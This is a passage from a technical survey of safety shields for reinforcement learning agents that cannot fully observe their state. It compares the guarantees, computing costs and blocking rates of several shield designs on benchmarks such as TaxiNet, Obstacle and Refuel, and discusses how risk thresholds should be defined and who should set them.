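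Scarbro and colleagues recognise this problem, which is why they do not prove the guarantee. They suggest repeatedly collecting new calibration images with the shielded agent and rebuilding the sets and the shield, but they leave it to future work to show that this leads to the guarantee. Each new shield could change the agent's route again, so the process may not settle.

Scarbro and Mangal concede that a changed route doesn't rule out conformal methods, since other researchers have developed corrections for such shifts. One correction gives more weight to calibration images from places the agent now visits more often. Even without a shift, coverage could be lower than 95% among the images on which the agent acts, because the 95% includes images for which the shield permits no action.

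Their own intervals avoid most of this problem because they describe the sensor separately for each state. In the example, the rates of 98% and 70% stay the same however often the aircraft visits the edge. This works only if the state records everything about the route that affects the sensor. The taxiing model divides the distance from the centreline into five ranges. If a controller keeps the aircraft at the outer end of one range, the images from that range may be harder to read than those in the data, which would change the sensor's error rates.

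### When the environment changes

Rain, darkness or a scratched lens can change the error rates in every state. Scarbro and Mangal call this deployment shift and present their intervals as a defence against it, but they also use the term for the difference between rates estimated from a finite sample and the true rates. Their theorem covers only that difference, because it assumes that the true rates during operation are the ones that produced the data.

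More data can even make the shield less tolerant of a real change. After 100 daytime images without a misreading, the 95% interval includes error rates up to 3.6%. After 10,000, it includes rates only up to 0.037%. If the rate at dusk is 3%, only the first interval contains it. A designer who expects different conditions can collect data in each and use an interval wide enough to cover all the results. The envelope would remain valid even if the light changed during a run, since it lets the rates vary within their intervals at every step.

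The different kinds of shield therefore fail for different reasons.

| What the shield relies on | Errors it tolerates | Errors that can break its guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible transitions and observations | Any error in the probabilities | A possibility missing from the list |
| Exact probabilities | None in general | Any understated danger |
| Intervals for transition probabilities | Sampling error, at the chosen confidence | A missing transition or a changed environment |
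| Intervals for a sensor's error rates | Sampling error and a changed route | Wrong transition probabilities or a changed sensor |
| Conformal sets | A chosen rate of perception errors | Images unlike the calibration data |

ProSh, which learns its cost estimate without a model, doesn't fit in the table because its guarantee depends on the largest error in that estimate.

The shields built from a fixed dataset and from exploration still need a list of possible transitions. They assign a probability of exactly zero to any transition not on the list, however much data they have. Clopper–Pearson intervals for a sensor, by contrast, have a positive upper bound even for a reading that never occurred in the data, so the shield allows for such misreadings.

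Suppose a rover's wheels can slip, and the designer lists one and two cells as the distances it might move in a step. On wet ground, the rover moves two cells far more often than it did on the dry ground where the designer collected data. A shield that uses only the list still works, but one that uses probability intervals estimated from the dry-ground data may permit actions that are now too dangerous. If the rover can also slide three cells, either shield may let it drive into a wall.

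## Whether shields under hidden state block too much and cost too much to compute

A shield for an agent that can't see the state may take too long to compute, or may be so strict that the agent can barely act, even when every probability in the shield's model is correct.

Computing time is a problem even for a zero-risk requirement. Junges and colleagues point out that deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe state is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time, but none can solve every case in polynomial time. The policy may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas an agent that sees the state needs no memory.

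### Why tolerating some risk makes the problem harder

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that optimal planning over an unlimited horizon is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Carr and colleagues cite the result for policies that maximise reward, but it also covers probability thresholds.

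Suppose an agent has no sensor. It can carry out any sequence of actions but must eventually stop, and stopping is safe in some states and fatal in others. Deciding whether some sequence has a risk below 5% is then equivalent to deciding whether a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a string and changes state at random, accepts some string with probability above 95%. Computer scientists had already proved the automaton question undecidable, and Madani and colleagues built on that proof. A program that tries all sequences in order of length will eventually find a good one if one exists. If it has found none so far, a longer one might still work, and there is no general rule for when to stop searching.

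A zero-risk requirement avoids this difficulty because only the belief support matters, and there are finitely many supports. For a requirement that tolerates some risk, designers can limit the horizon so that the number of histories is finite, but there can still be too many to check in practice. For example, with 4 actions, 3 observations and 20 steps, there are at most 12²⁰ histories, or about 4 · 10²¹.

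Most methods therefore also approximate. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* describes earlier work that plans for only a sample of the possible events. Other methods maximise a discounted reward that includes a penalty for accidents, but Junges and colleagues note that enforcing probabilities close to 0 or 1 this way requires a discount factor close to 1, which makes the computation much slower. At each step, Scarbro and Mangal's shield tests a condition that is sufficient to bound the risk over a fixed number of steps. The shield does not have to determine whether a safe policy exists, so it may block every action even when there is one.

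### Counting the supports

Each of n states can be either in the belief support or outside it, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. The support can't be empty, so at most 2ⁿ − 1 remain. That is at most 7 supports for three states, about a million for 20, and about 137 billion for 37.

A good sensor reduces the number of supports, because a support contains only states that could have produced the latest reading. The 11-cell maze in which the agent senses open directions would have 2,047 supports without a sensor, but has only 20 with one. Each additional state that looks the same doubles the count, so 30 indistinguishable states alone would give about 1.07 billion supports (2³⁰), close to the roughly 1.1 billion in the 37-state problem.

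The amount of hidden information can affect how long a shield takes to compute more than the size of the model does. In tests that Carr and colleagues published in 2025, a shield for the 257-state Obstacle maze took 6,314 seconds to compute. A shield for Evade, where the agent can see nearby cells and scan the rest, took 1,510 seconds even though its model has 10,368 states.

### Solving one room at a time

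*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* splits the model into parts and combines the results with the online planner POMCP. POMCP represents the belief by particles, which are sampled guesses at the true state. At each step, it simulates thousands of possible futures, records the outcomes in a search tree, and takes the action with the best average return.

For a map of four rooms, the program starts with the room that contains the goal and computes its winning region. In a neighbouring room, it treats the exits that lead into that region as goals and computes a winning region there. It continues from room to room until nothing changes. The shield then uses all the regions together.

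The researchers tested two ways of using the shield in the search. Before the search begins, prior pruning removes any currently available action that is unsafe. On-the-fly backtracking also checks actions during the simulations and cuts off a branch as soon as its simulated states leave the winning region. The table shows results with the room-by-room shield, averaged over ten runs.

| Environment | States | Visits to unsafe states per run, no shield | Return, prior pruning | Return, on-the-fly backtracking |
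|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample, 8 × 8 | about 37,000 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample, 9 × 9 | about 1.2 million | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

The shielded planner never entered an unsafe state. In the last three environments, the program couldn't compute a shield for the whole map within an hour, but it could compute one for each room separately. Planning took at most about 1.5 seconds per step, with or without a shield.

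On-the-fly backtracking earned more reward than prior pruning, which leaves unsafe shortcuts in the simulations. An action can then look valuable because it leads towards a shortcut the shield will later block.

Solving rooms separately can reject some safe positions. In one example, a robot stands just inside a room, next to the boundary with a neighbouring room. Every move further in might hit an obstacle, so the robot has to step back into the neighbouring room and try again, because it may slide two cells forward instead of one. If it moves only one cell, it ends up where it started. The two positions on either side of the boundary are therefore each safe only if the other is. A program that adds one room at a time never accepts either position, although a shield for the whole map accepts both.

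Approximating the belief with particles weakens the zero-risk guarantee. If the true state has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the belief, a random sample of 10,000 particles misses it about 37% of the time, and the shield may then approve an action that is unsafe in that state. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend a large sample. Tracking the exact support, as Carr and colleagues do for learning agents, would avoid the problem.

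### Sub-shields that must all agree

The 2025 paper by Carr and colleagues applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The designer divides the model into submodels, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each submodel also includes the states outside its border that the agent can reach in one action, and a run ends when it reaches one of these states. The program computes a sub-shield for each submodel and can do this in parallel.

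During a run, each sub-shield uses only the part of the belief support that lies in its own submodel. The agent may take an action only if every sub-shield allows it. For example, if the agent might be in either the top-left or the top-right quadrant, the sub-shields for both quadrants must allow the action.

The table gives the sizes of the whole model and a submodel, and the time needed for each approach. The program timed out after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

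| Environment | States, whole model | Time for one shield | States, submodel | Time for all sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
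| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but the listed sizes show smaller increases. The largest model solved with sub-shields has about five times as many states as the largest solved with one shield in Intercept, and 1.6 times as many in Obstacle. The size of the 16 × 16 Evade grid isn't listed because the whole model was too large to build. If none of its 16 submodels has more than the listed 14,501 states, the whole model has at most about 232,000 states, 22 times as many as the largest Evade model solved with one shield.

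Agents with sub-shields had no safety violations, but they learned more slowly in small environments. During training they completed 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both groups completed 95%.

The method also has a theoretical gap. Carr and colleagues prove that no permitted action leads to an unsafe state, but they don't prove that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the agent might be in either of two quadrants, and only "left" is safe in one while only "right" is safe in the other. Each sub-shield has a safe action for its own part of the support, but no action is safe in both. A single shield would have kept the agent out of this situation. The high completion rates suggest that such conflicts were rare in the tests.

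Both methods need a person to decide how to divide the model. Carr and colleagues suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them. Such a division helps on a map of rooms with narrow doors, but it would help little with a taxiing aircraft, where every position is a step or two from every other.

### Five shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal measured how much different shields block by running the same trained controller with each shield. A run fails if it reaches a failure state, gets stuck if the shield blocks every action, and is safe if neither happens before the time limit. The failure rate and the stuck rate are the shares of runs that fail and that get stuck.

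They compared five shields:

- The observation shield uses only the latest reading. It treats all states as equally likely beforehand and permits an action if its probability of being acceptable is high enough.
- The single-belief shield updates one belief over the whole run, using the best estimate of the sensor's error rates.
- The envelope shield tests each action against every belief that fits the uncertain error rates.
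- The sampling shield replaces the envelope with up to 500 sampled beliefs.
- The support-based shield requires zero risk in every state that the agent can't rule out.

The four benchmarks differ in how much a reading reveals. TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft, has 16 states and 16 readings, but the readings are often wrong. Obstacle is a grid of 50 states with only 3 readings. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 states and 82 readings. Refuel has 344 states and 29 readings. Scarbro and Mangal hid the Refuel readings that show a crash or an empty tank, because the original version was so easy for a trained controller that a shield could hardly improve the controller's safety.

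The table gives each shield's failure rate followed by its stuck rate, at the threshold β with the fewest failures. Each figure comes from 200 runs, with sensor error rates drawn at random from their intervals.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8.5%, 91.5% | 1%, 99% | 1.5%, 0% | 0%, 97.5% |
| Single-belief | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52.5% | 1.5%, 0% | 0%, 84% |
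| Envelope | 25.5%, 21.5% | 5.5%, 80.5% | too expensive | too expensive |
| Sampling | 26.5%, 26.5% | 8.5%, 86% | 0.5%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| Support-based | 9%, 91% | 1%, 99% | 1.5%, 0% | too expensive |

When Scarbro and Mangal searched for the sensor error rates that caused the most failures, the support-based shield failed in 2% of Obstacle runs and got stuck in 98%.

A zero-risk shield should never fail. The measured failures may come from runs that start in the failure state. Each model has one such state, so a uniformly random start would produce failure rates of about 6% in TaxiNet, 2% in Obstacle and 1% in CartPole, close to the measured rates. If so, a shield could have prevented almost none of the CartPole failures, and the benchmark is a poor test of the shields.

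The stuck rate doesn't show what would happen after a run gets stuck. An aircraft on a taxiway could brake and call for help, but a cart that stops reacting drops its pole, so for some systems a stuck run is a failure.

### What the lower failure rates cost

Obstacle is the best case for the envelope shield, which failed there about a third as often as the single-belief shield, partly because it stopped more runs. Only 14% of runs with the envelope were safe, compared with 31.5% with a single belief. Among the runs that didn't get stuck, the failure rates were much closer, at 28% with the envelope and 34% with a single belief.

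Choosing β to maximise safe runs instead of minimising failures changes the ranking.

| Shield | Safe runs, TaxiNet | Safe runs, Obstacle | Safe runs, Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 36% | 9.5% | 97% |
| Single-belief | 63% | 42% | 62% |
| Envelope | 53% | 31% | too expensive |
| Sampling | 60% | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| Support-based | 0% | 0% | too expensive |

In Refuel, the observation shield did best, although it was the crudest. At β = 0.5, it never got stuck and failed in 3% of runs, while the single-belief shield got stuck in 37.5%. The observation shield probably left most of the controller's choices unchanged, and the controller was already good.

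The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet also depends on the settings. Scarbro and Mangal repeated the test with wider and narrower intervals for the sensor's error rates, using β = 0.9 and the search for the worst rates. At the best interval width for each shield, the envelope failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 29.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 200 runs. The envelope got stuck in 19.5% of these runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

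Some of the envelope's strictness comes from the boxes that enclose the possible beliefs. On TaxiNet, the lowest score in the box was on average about 5 percentage points below the lowest score among sampled beliefs. With β = 0.95, an action whose lowest score among the possible beliefs is 0.97 could therefore fail the test. The sample may miss the worst beliefs, so the boxes could be somewhat tighter than this figure suggests.

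When any of the five shields rejected the controller's choice, the program picked a permitted action at random. Using the permitted action the controller ranked highest might have led to fewer failures for all five. The results also don't include the controller without a shield, so they show how the shields compare but not how much any of them improves safety.

### Computing time during the run

On TaxiNet, one decision took an average of 0.009 milliseconds with a single belief, 21 with sampling and 83 with the envelope. The envelope is fast enough for a slow aircraft, but each added state makes its linear programs larger and more numerous. With 82 states, the envelope required too much computation to run. The sampling shield still worked on Refuel, which has 344 states, at 384 milliseconds per decision.

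The support-based shield, by contrast, decides within microseconds during the run, but the program must compute the winning region beforehand. In Refuel, the program tried to list all the supports that the agent could reach and found too many. A support-based shield may still be feasible there, because the solver method of Junges and colleagues avoids such a list and solved an earlier version of Refuel within seconds. The version with hidden fuel and crash readings could be harder, and Scarbro and Mangal didn't try the solver on it.

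### When zero risk costs little and gains little

A zero-risk shield doesn't always stop the agent from making progress. In Evade, where the agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, Carr and colleagues found that the shield often didn't restrict the agent at all. When it did, the agent usually had a good alternative. At one point the shield blocked "south", but "east" was just as useful. Later it blocked both, and the agent scanned the grid instead, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

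The shield also brought little benefit because the collisions it prevented were so unlikely, and Carr and colleagues add that it could lower performance. It is still worth having if a single collision is unacceptable, but average reward won't reflect its value.

In Obstacle, how much a shield blocks depends heavily on the sensor. In Carr and colleagues' version, where the readings are always right, even a shielded agent that moved at random reached the exit. Scarbro and Mangal added noise to the readings, and the same kind of shield blocked nearly every run. A noisy reading probably rules out few states, so the support stays too large for any action to be safe in every state it contains.

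### Which problems suit which shield

A support-based shield suits an agent whose readings are incomplete but reliable, and which can easily find out more before it commits to an action. If the map has weakly connected parts, splitting it makes larger models feasible, but the shield loses some safe positions or the agent learns more slowly.

If the readings are often wrong, the shield has to take probabilities into account. A single belief is the sensible default, since it takes almost no computation and leaves the agent the most freedom in TaxiNet and Obstacle. The envelope is worth the extra computation when the error rates are poorly known, the model has a few dozen states and the agent can stop safely. Even the observation shield is enough when each reading nearly identifies the state, as in CartPole.

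This advice is based on very small models. CartPole divides position, speed, angle and rotation speed into only three ranges each, and TaxiNet uses five distances from the centreline and three headings. With ten ranges for each quantity, CartPole would have 10,001 states, and an envelope of the same kind would require solving about 20,000 linear programs for every decision.

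## What a bounded risk promises

A designer who can compute a shield still has to choose the risk limit it will enforce and the period that limit covers. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% collision limit for a taxi, which could apply to a trip, a year or the taxi's whole working life. If the taxi makes 6,000 trips a year, a limit of 0.5% per trip permits an average of 30 collisions a year. If it works for ten years at that rate, a limit of 0.5% over its whole life permits roughly one collision per 12 million trips.

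To give a percentage a precise meaning, the designer has to specify the period it covers, the moment from which to judge the risk, the event it refers to, and the kind of uncertainty it describes.

### Over what period

Suppose a shield keeps the probability of an accident at or below 0.001 at every step, whatever has happened so far. Over 1,000 steps, the total risk can still reach 63%, as in the earlier example of an unavoidable risk. To keep the total to 1%, the designer would have to lower the limit per step to about 0.00001.

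The words "whatever has happened so far" matter because the risk at one step can depend on what happened at earlier steps. Suppose a component is certain to fail at one of 1,000 steps, each equally likely. Seen from the start, the risk at each step is 0.001, but if the component survives 999 steps, it is certain to fail at the last one.

Risk also adds up over episodes. Carr and colleagues trained their agents for 5,000 episodes. A limit of 1% per episode would permit an average of 50 violations, and a constant risk of 1% would make at least one violation practically certain.

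Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that their agent trains "with no constraint violations incurred". Their constraint limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so the agent can meet it throughout training and still reach one occasionally. In their small colour bomb grid, the threshold was 5% and training took 25,000 steps. If each run lasted its full 100 steps, there were 250 runs, and an average of 12.5 of them could reach a bomb without violating the constraint.

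For endless runs, the usual remedy is to limit risk over a fixed number of steps, but this doesn't cap the total risk if the shield starts a new period at every step, as many do. One of the drone shields in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permitted an action if the drone could still keep its risk over the next 20 steps to at most 5%. Suppose the drone can always choose between a safe action and one with a 5% risk of an immediate crash. The shield permits the risky action because the drone could choose the safe one for the other 19 steps. A new 20-step period begins at the next step, so the shield permits the risky action again. A drone that takes it every time has a 64% risk of crashing within 20 steps, even though the shield applied its limit correctly each time.

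A moving horizon can also miss a danger until it is too late to avoid it. Suppose a one-way corridor leads to an unavoidable crash after 25 steps. At the entrance, the risk over the next 20 steps is zero, so the shield lets the drone in. Five steps later the crash is within the horizon, and every action has a risk of 1. A shield that looks ahead to the end of the mission would have kept the drone out of the corridor. To stop risks from accumulating, that shield would also have to track the risk already taken, as a risk budget does.

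### Limits at the start and limits at every moment

A risk budget limits the total risk measured from the start of the run, and Heck and colleagues define their threshold the same way. A policy can therefore meet a 1% limit and still be certain to crash once it reaches a state that occurs in one run out of a hundred, just as an acceptable policy at the two-branch fork can be fatal on one side. The operator's promise about the fleet holds, but it does not protect the people in a vehicle that has reached that state.

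*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time about whether tunnel A is rocky, and the expected cost of a run may not exceed 5.

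After a reading of "rocky", the probability of rocks is 0.8, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. After "not rocky", the expected cost is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 at the start and meets the limit. The best policy under this limit therefore enters tunnel A even when the rover has good evidence of rocks and a harmless alternative. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

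They propose a limit that must hold after every possible history. The expected cost of the actions so far plus that of the rest of the run may not exceed the original limit. They also consider a worst-case limit, which no single run may exceed. The table applies all three limits to the cave.

| When the limit of 5 applies | Tunnel A after "rocky" | Tunnel A after "not rocky" | Expected cost if the rover uses tunnel A whenever it may |
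|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | allowed | allowed | 5 |
| After every history | forbidden | allowed | 1 |
| In every single run | forbidden | forbidden | 0 |

The stricter limits usually reduce reward. Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm, ARCS, which applies the limit after every history, with CGCP, an existing planner that applies it only at the start. A run counts as over the limit if, at any point, the expected cost of the agent's actions so far exceeded the limit.

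| Problem | Runs over the limit, CGCP | Runs over the limit, ARCS | Reward, CGCP | Reward, ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 0% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Larger cave | 50% | 0% | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Tiger (find the safe door by listening) | 75% | 0% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 0% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 0% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 0% | 10.78 | 6.61 |

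ARCS's rewards, which Ho and colleagues describe as competitive, were more than a third lower than CGCP's in three problems. Some of the difference comes from the algorithm rather than the limit. When they raised the limit so far that it had no effect, ARCS still guaranteed a reward of only −1.4 in Tiger, compared with 1.9 for CGCP. ARCS may also search forever without finding a policy that it can prove acceptable.

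In other ways, applying the limit after every history makes planning easier. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, and a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later in the run. If the limit applies only at the start, an agent that replans partway through may abandon its original plan. In the simplified cave, CGCP's reward fell from 12 to about 6, below that of ARCS, when it replanned at every step.

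A limit that applies at every moment can also rule out the safer of two actions. Suppose the risk of a crash from any state the agent reaches may not exceed 20%. An action with a 1% risk of an immediate crash meets this limit. An action with a 1% chance of leading to a state where every policy has a 30% risk doesn't, because the risk in that state would exceed the limit. But the second action's total risk is only 0.3%, compared with 1% for the first.

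An operator who wants the most reward for a given number of accidents therefore has reason to limit the risk as measured at the start. But a passenger has reason to want the risk limited at every moment, because a low average across the fleet doesn't protect someone whose vehicle is already in a dangerous state.

Ho and colleagues limit the expected cost of what the agent will actually do, so a shield that tests only the minimal risk of each action doesn't provide the same limit.

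### Probability, number and cost

Most threshold-based shields limit the probability that a run contains any violation, but not how many violations follow the first one.

| What can happen in a run | Probability of any violation | Expected number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of one violation | 1% | 0.01 |
| A 1% chance of a hundred violations | 1% | 1 |
| Exactly one violation every time | 100% | 1 |

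A 1% limit on the probability of a violation allows the first two cases and treats them alike. A limit of 1 on the expected number of violations allows all three. The probability and the expected number are equal if a run ends at its first violation, as it does when a drone crashes. They can differ if the run continues, as when a robot touches an obstacle, drives on and touches another.

Markov's inequality gives a bound on the probability from the expected number. If N is the number of violations in a run, then for any k > 0

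P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N] / k

This holds because runs with at least k violations contribute at least k · P(N ≥ k) to the average. With k = 1, the probability of any violation is at most the expected number. If a method can only limit expected cost, a designer can therefore give each violation a cost of 1 and set the limit to 0.01, so that the probability of any violation is at most 1%. With a limit of 10, at most 10% of runs have 100 or more violations, but every run may have several.

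The designer needs a cap on the number of violations per run to convert a limit on the probability of any violation into a limit on the expected number. If a robot can have at most one violation per step and a run lasts 1,000 steps, a 1% limit on the probability of any violation during the run permits an expected number of up to 10.

Discounting weakens the bound that Markov's inequality gives on the probability of a violation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 in ProSh. A violation at the last of 1,000 steps then adds only about 0.0067 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would permit a policy that is certain to commit a violation at that step. To keep the probability of a violation over the whole run at or below 1%, the designer would have to lower the cost limit to about 0.00007.

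The same researchers describe their shielded actions as "safe in expectation". In their small example, the cost limit is 0.5 and the best policy takes a costly action half of the time. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but a run with that action can cost more than the limit.

Expected cost can distinguish minor harm from serious harm, whereas a single probability limit treats a scratch and an injury alike if both count as unsafe. But to add up different harms, the designer has to decide how many scratches are as bad as an injury. If a scratch has a cost of 1 and an injury has a cost of 1,000, a limit of 1 permits either a scratch in every run or an injury in one run out of a thousand. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm avoids this comparison. Ho and colleagues' definition allows several limits, but ARCS can handle only one.

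An outcome that the operator would call a failure may also satisfy a guarantee. The bound Scarbro and Mangal prove covers only whether the system stays in a set of safe states, so a run that gets stuck because the shield blocks every action doesn't count as unsafe. On the Obstacle grid, the envelope shield's guaranteed probability of staying safe for 25 steps was 28%. There, 94.5% of runs avoided failure, but that includes the 80.5% of runs that got stuck.

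### Chance, hidden state and data

When an aircraft taxis by camera, a gust of wind may push it aside, and it may be further left than the camera suggests. The images that engineers used to measure the camera's error rates may also have been unusually clear. The wind and the aircraft's true position can differ from one trip to the next, but every aircraft with the same shield depends on those same images on every trip.

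Scarbro and Mangal keep the uncertainty about the data separate in their guarantee. Suppose the confidence level is 95%, β is 0.99, the base shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the aircraft in the safe set, and a run lasts 20 steps. With the correction described earlier, their theorem then means the following in plain words:

Engineers build a shield from a randomly drawn set of labelled images. There is at least a 95% chance that they draw a set whose shield keeps the aircraft safe for 20 steps in at least 82% of runs.

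The 82% is about 0.99²⁰. It includes both chance in the environment and uncertainty about the hidden state, which the designer can combine because both describe what happens across runs with the same shield.

The 95% is the confidence that the data used to build the shield are good. Multiplying it by 82% gives about 78%, which is a correct lower bound on the probability of a safe run if the engineers draw new images and build a new shield for every run. In practice, a thousand aircraft would share one shield, and the combined figure of about 777 safe runs would describe neither of the two possible cases. If the data are good, at least 818 of the thousand runs stay safe on average. If the data are bad, the theorem guarantees nothing, and all thousand could fail.

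The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many possible datasets, not the probability that a particular finished shield is good. Once the engineers have drawn the images, the true error rates either lie inside the intervals or they don't. To calculate a probability for one shield, the engineers would also have to decide, before seeing the data, how likely each possible set of error rates is.

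The three kinds of uncertainty also need different remedies. Another camera reading can help locate the aircraft, but it can't correct a wrong estimate of the camera's error rates. More labelled images can improve that estimate, but they don't make the wind less variable.

### "Never" and "with probability zero"

In a finite model with discrete time steps, an agent with zero probability of reaching an unsafe state never reaches one. Any path to an unsafe state would be a finite sequence of steps, each with positive probability, so the path would have positive probability too.

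The two expressions can mean different things when the requirement is to reach a goal, as with the endless series of tails. They also differ when quantities vary continuously. The probability that the wind blows at exactly 7 metres per second, to infinitely many decimal places, is usually zero, but the wind could still blow at that speed.

### Whether to accept a threshold, and who should set it

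Jansen and colleagues accept some risk mainly because a risk-free policy may not exist. They add that small short-term risks may let an agent explore efficiently and so reduce its long-term risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of sensors and motors, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. Assuming that they never fail would be too optimistic, and assuming that they always fail would be too pessimistic to be useful. A designer who insists on zero risk may be tempted to leave such failures out of the model, which would not make the system any safer.

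The main argument against a threshold is that an agent may use all the risk it allows. In the large drone task, with a threshold of 20%, the offline shield of Heck and colleagues let the reward-seeking agent take a 20% risk, although a policy with no risk existed. Such shields are meant to allow this, because their designers want them to interfere as little as possible. The threshold is therefore a realistic estimate of the risk that people will face, and whoever sets it should be willing to accept accidents at that rate.

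If the minimal risk at the start of a run is above zero, as for the vehicle with the unavoidable crossing, the only way to avoid all risk is not to operate the system. If it is zero, any risk the threshold permits is for the sake of reward. The delivery drone that flew between the buildings could have flown around them, but it would have earned less. An unavoidable risk is much easier to justify than one that only makes deliveries faster.

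According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, absolute guarantees can be essential for some safety-critical applications, but a low risk of collision may be acceptable where absolute safety is unrealistic. The article lists how to provide "meaningful probabilistic guarantees" among the remaining challenges.

In all of these methods, the designer or user sets the threshold. There is a good case for someone else setting it when the operator benefits but pedestrians bear part of the risk. Shielding makes this practical because it separates the safety requirement from the agent's reward. A regulator could set a threshold without knowing how the agent learns or what it is rewarded for.

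*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a shield could change its risk limit during operation, tightening it when the agent's new behaviour approaches unsafe regions and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. This may help the agent to learn, but without a separate cap on the total risk, nobody could tell the people exposed to it in advance how much to expect. The agent's performance would also influence a limit meant to restrain the agent.

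A regulator who sets a percentage would also have to specify what counts as a run, which collisions count, and the confidence level for the data. Otherwise, under a limit of 1% per run, a designer could raise the permitted risk per delivery from 1% to 9.6% by dividing each delivery into ten runs. The designer could also count only collisions above a certain speed, or use a lower confidence level.
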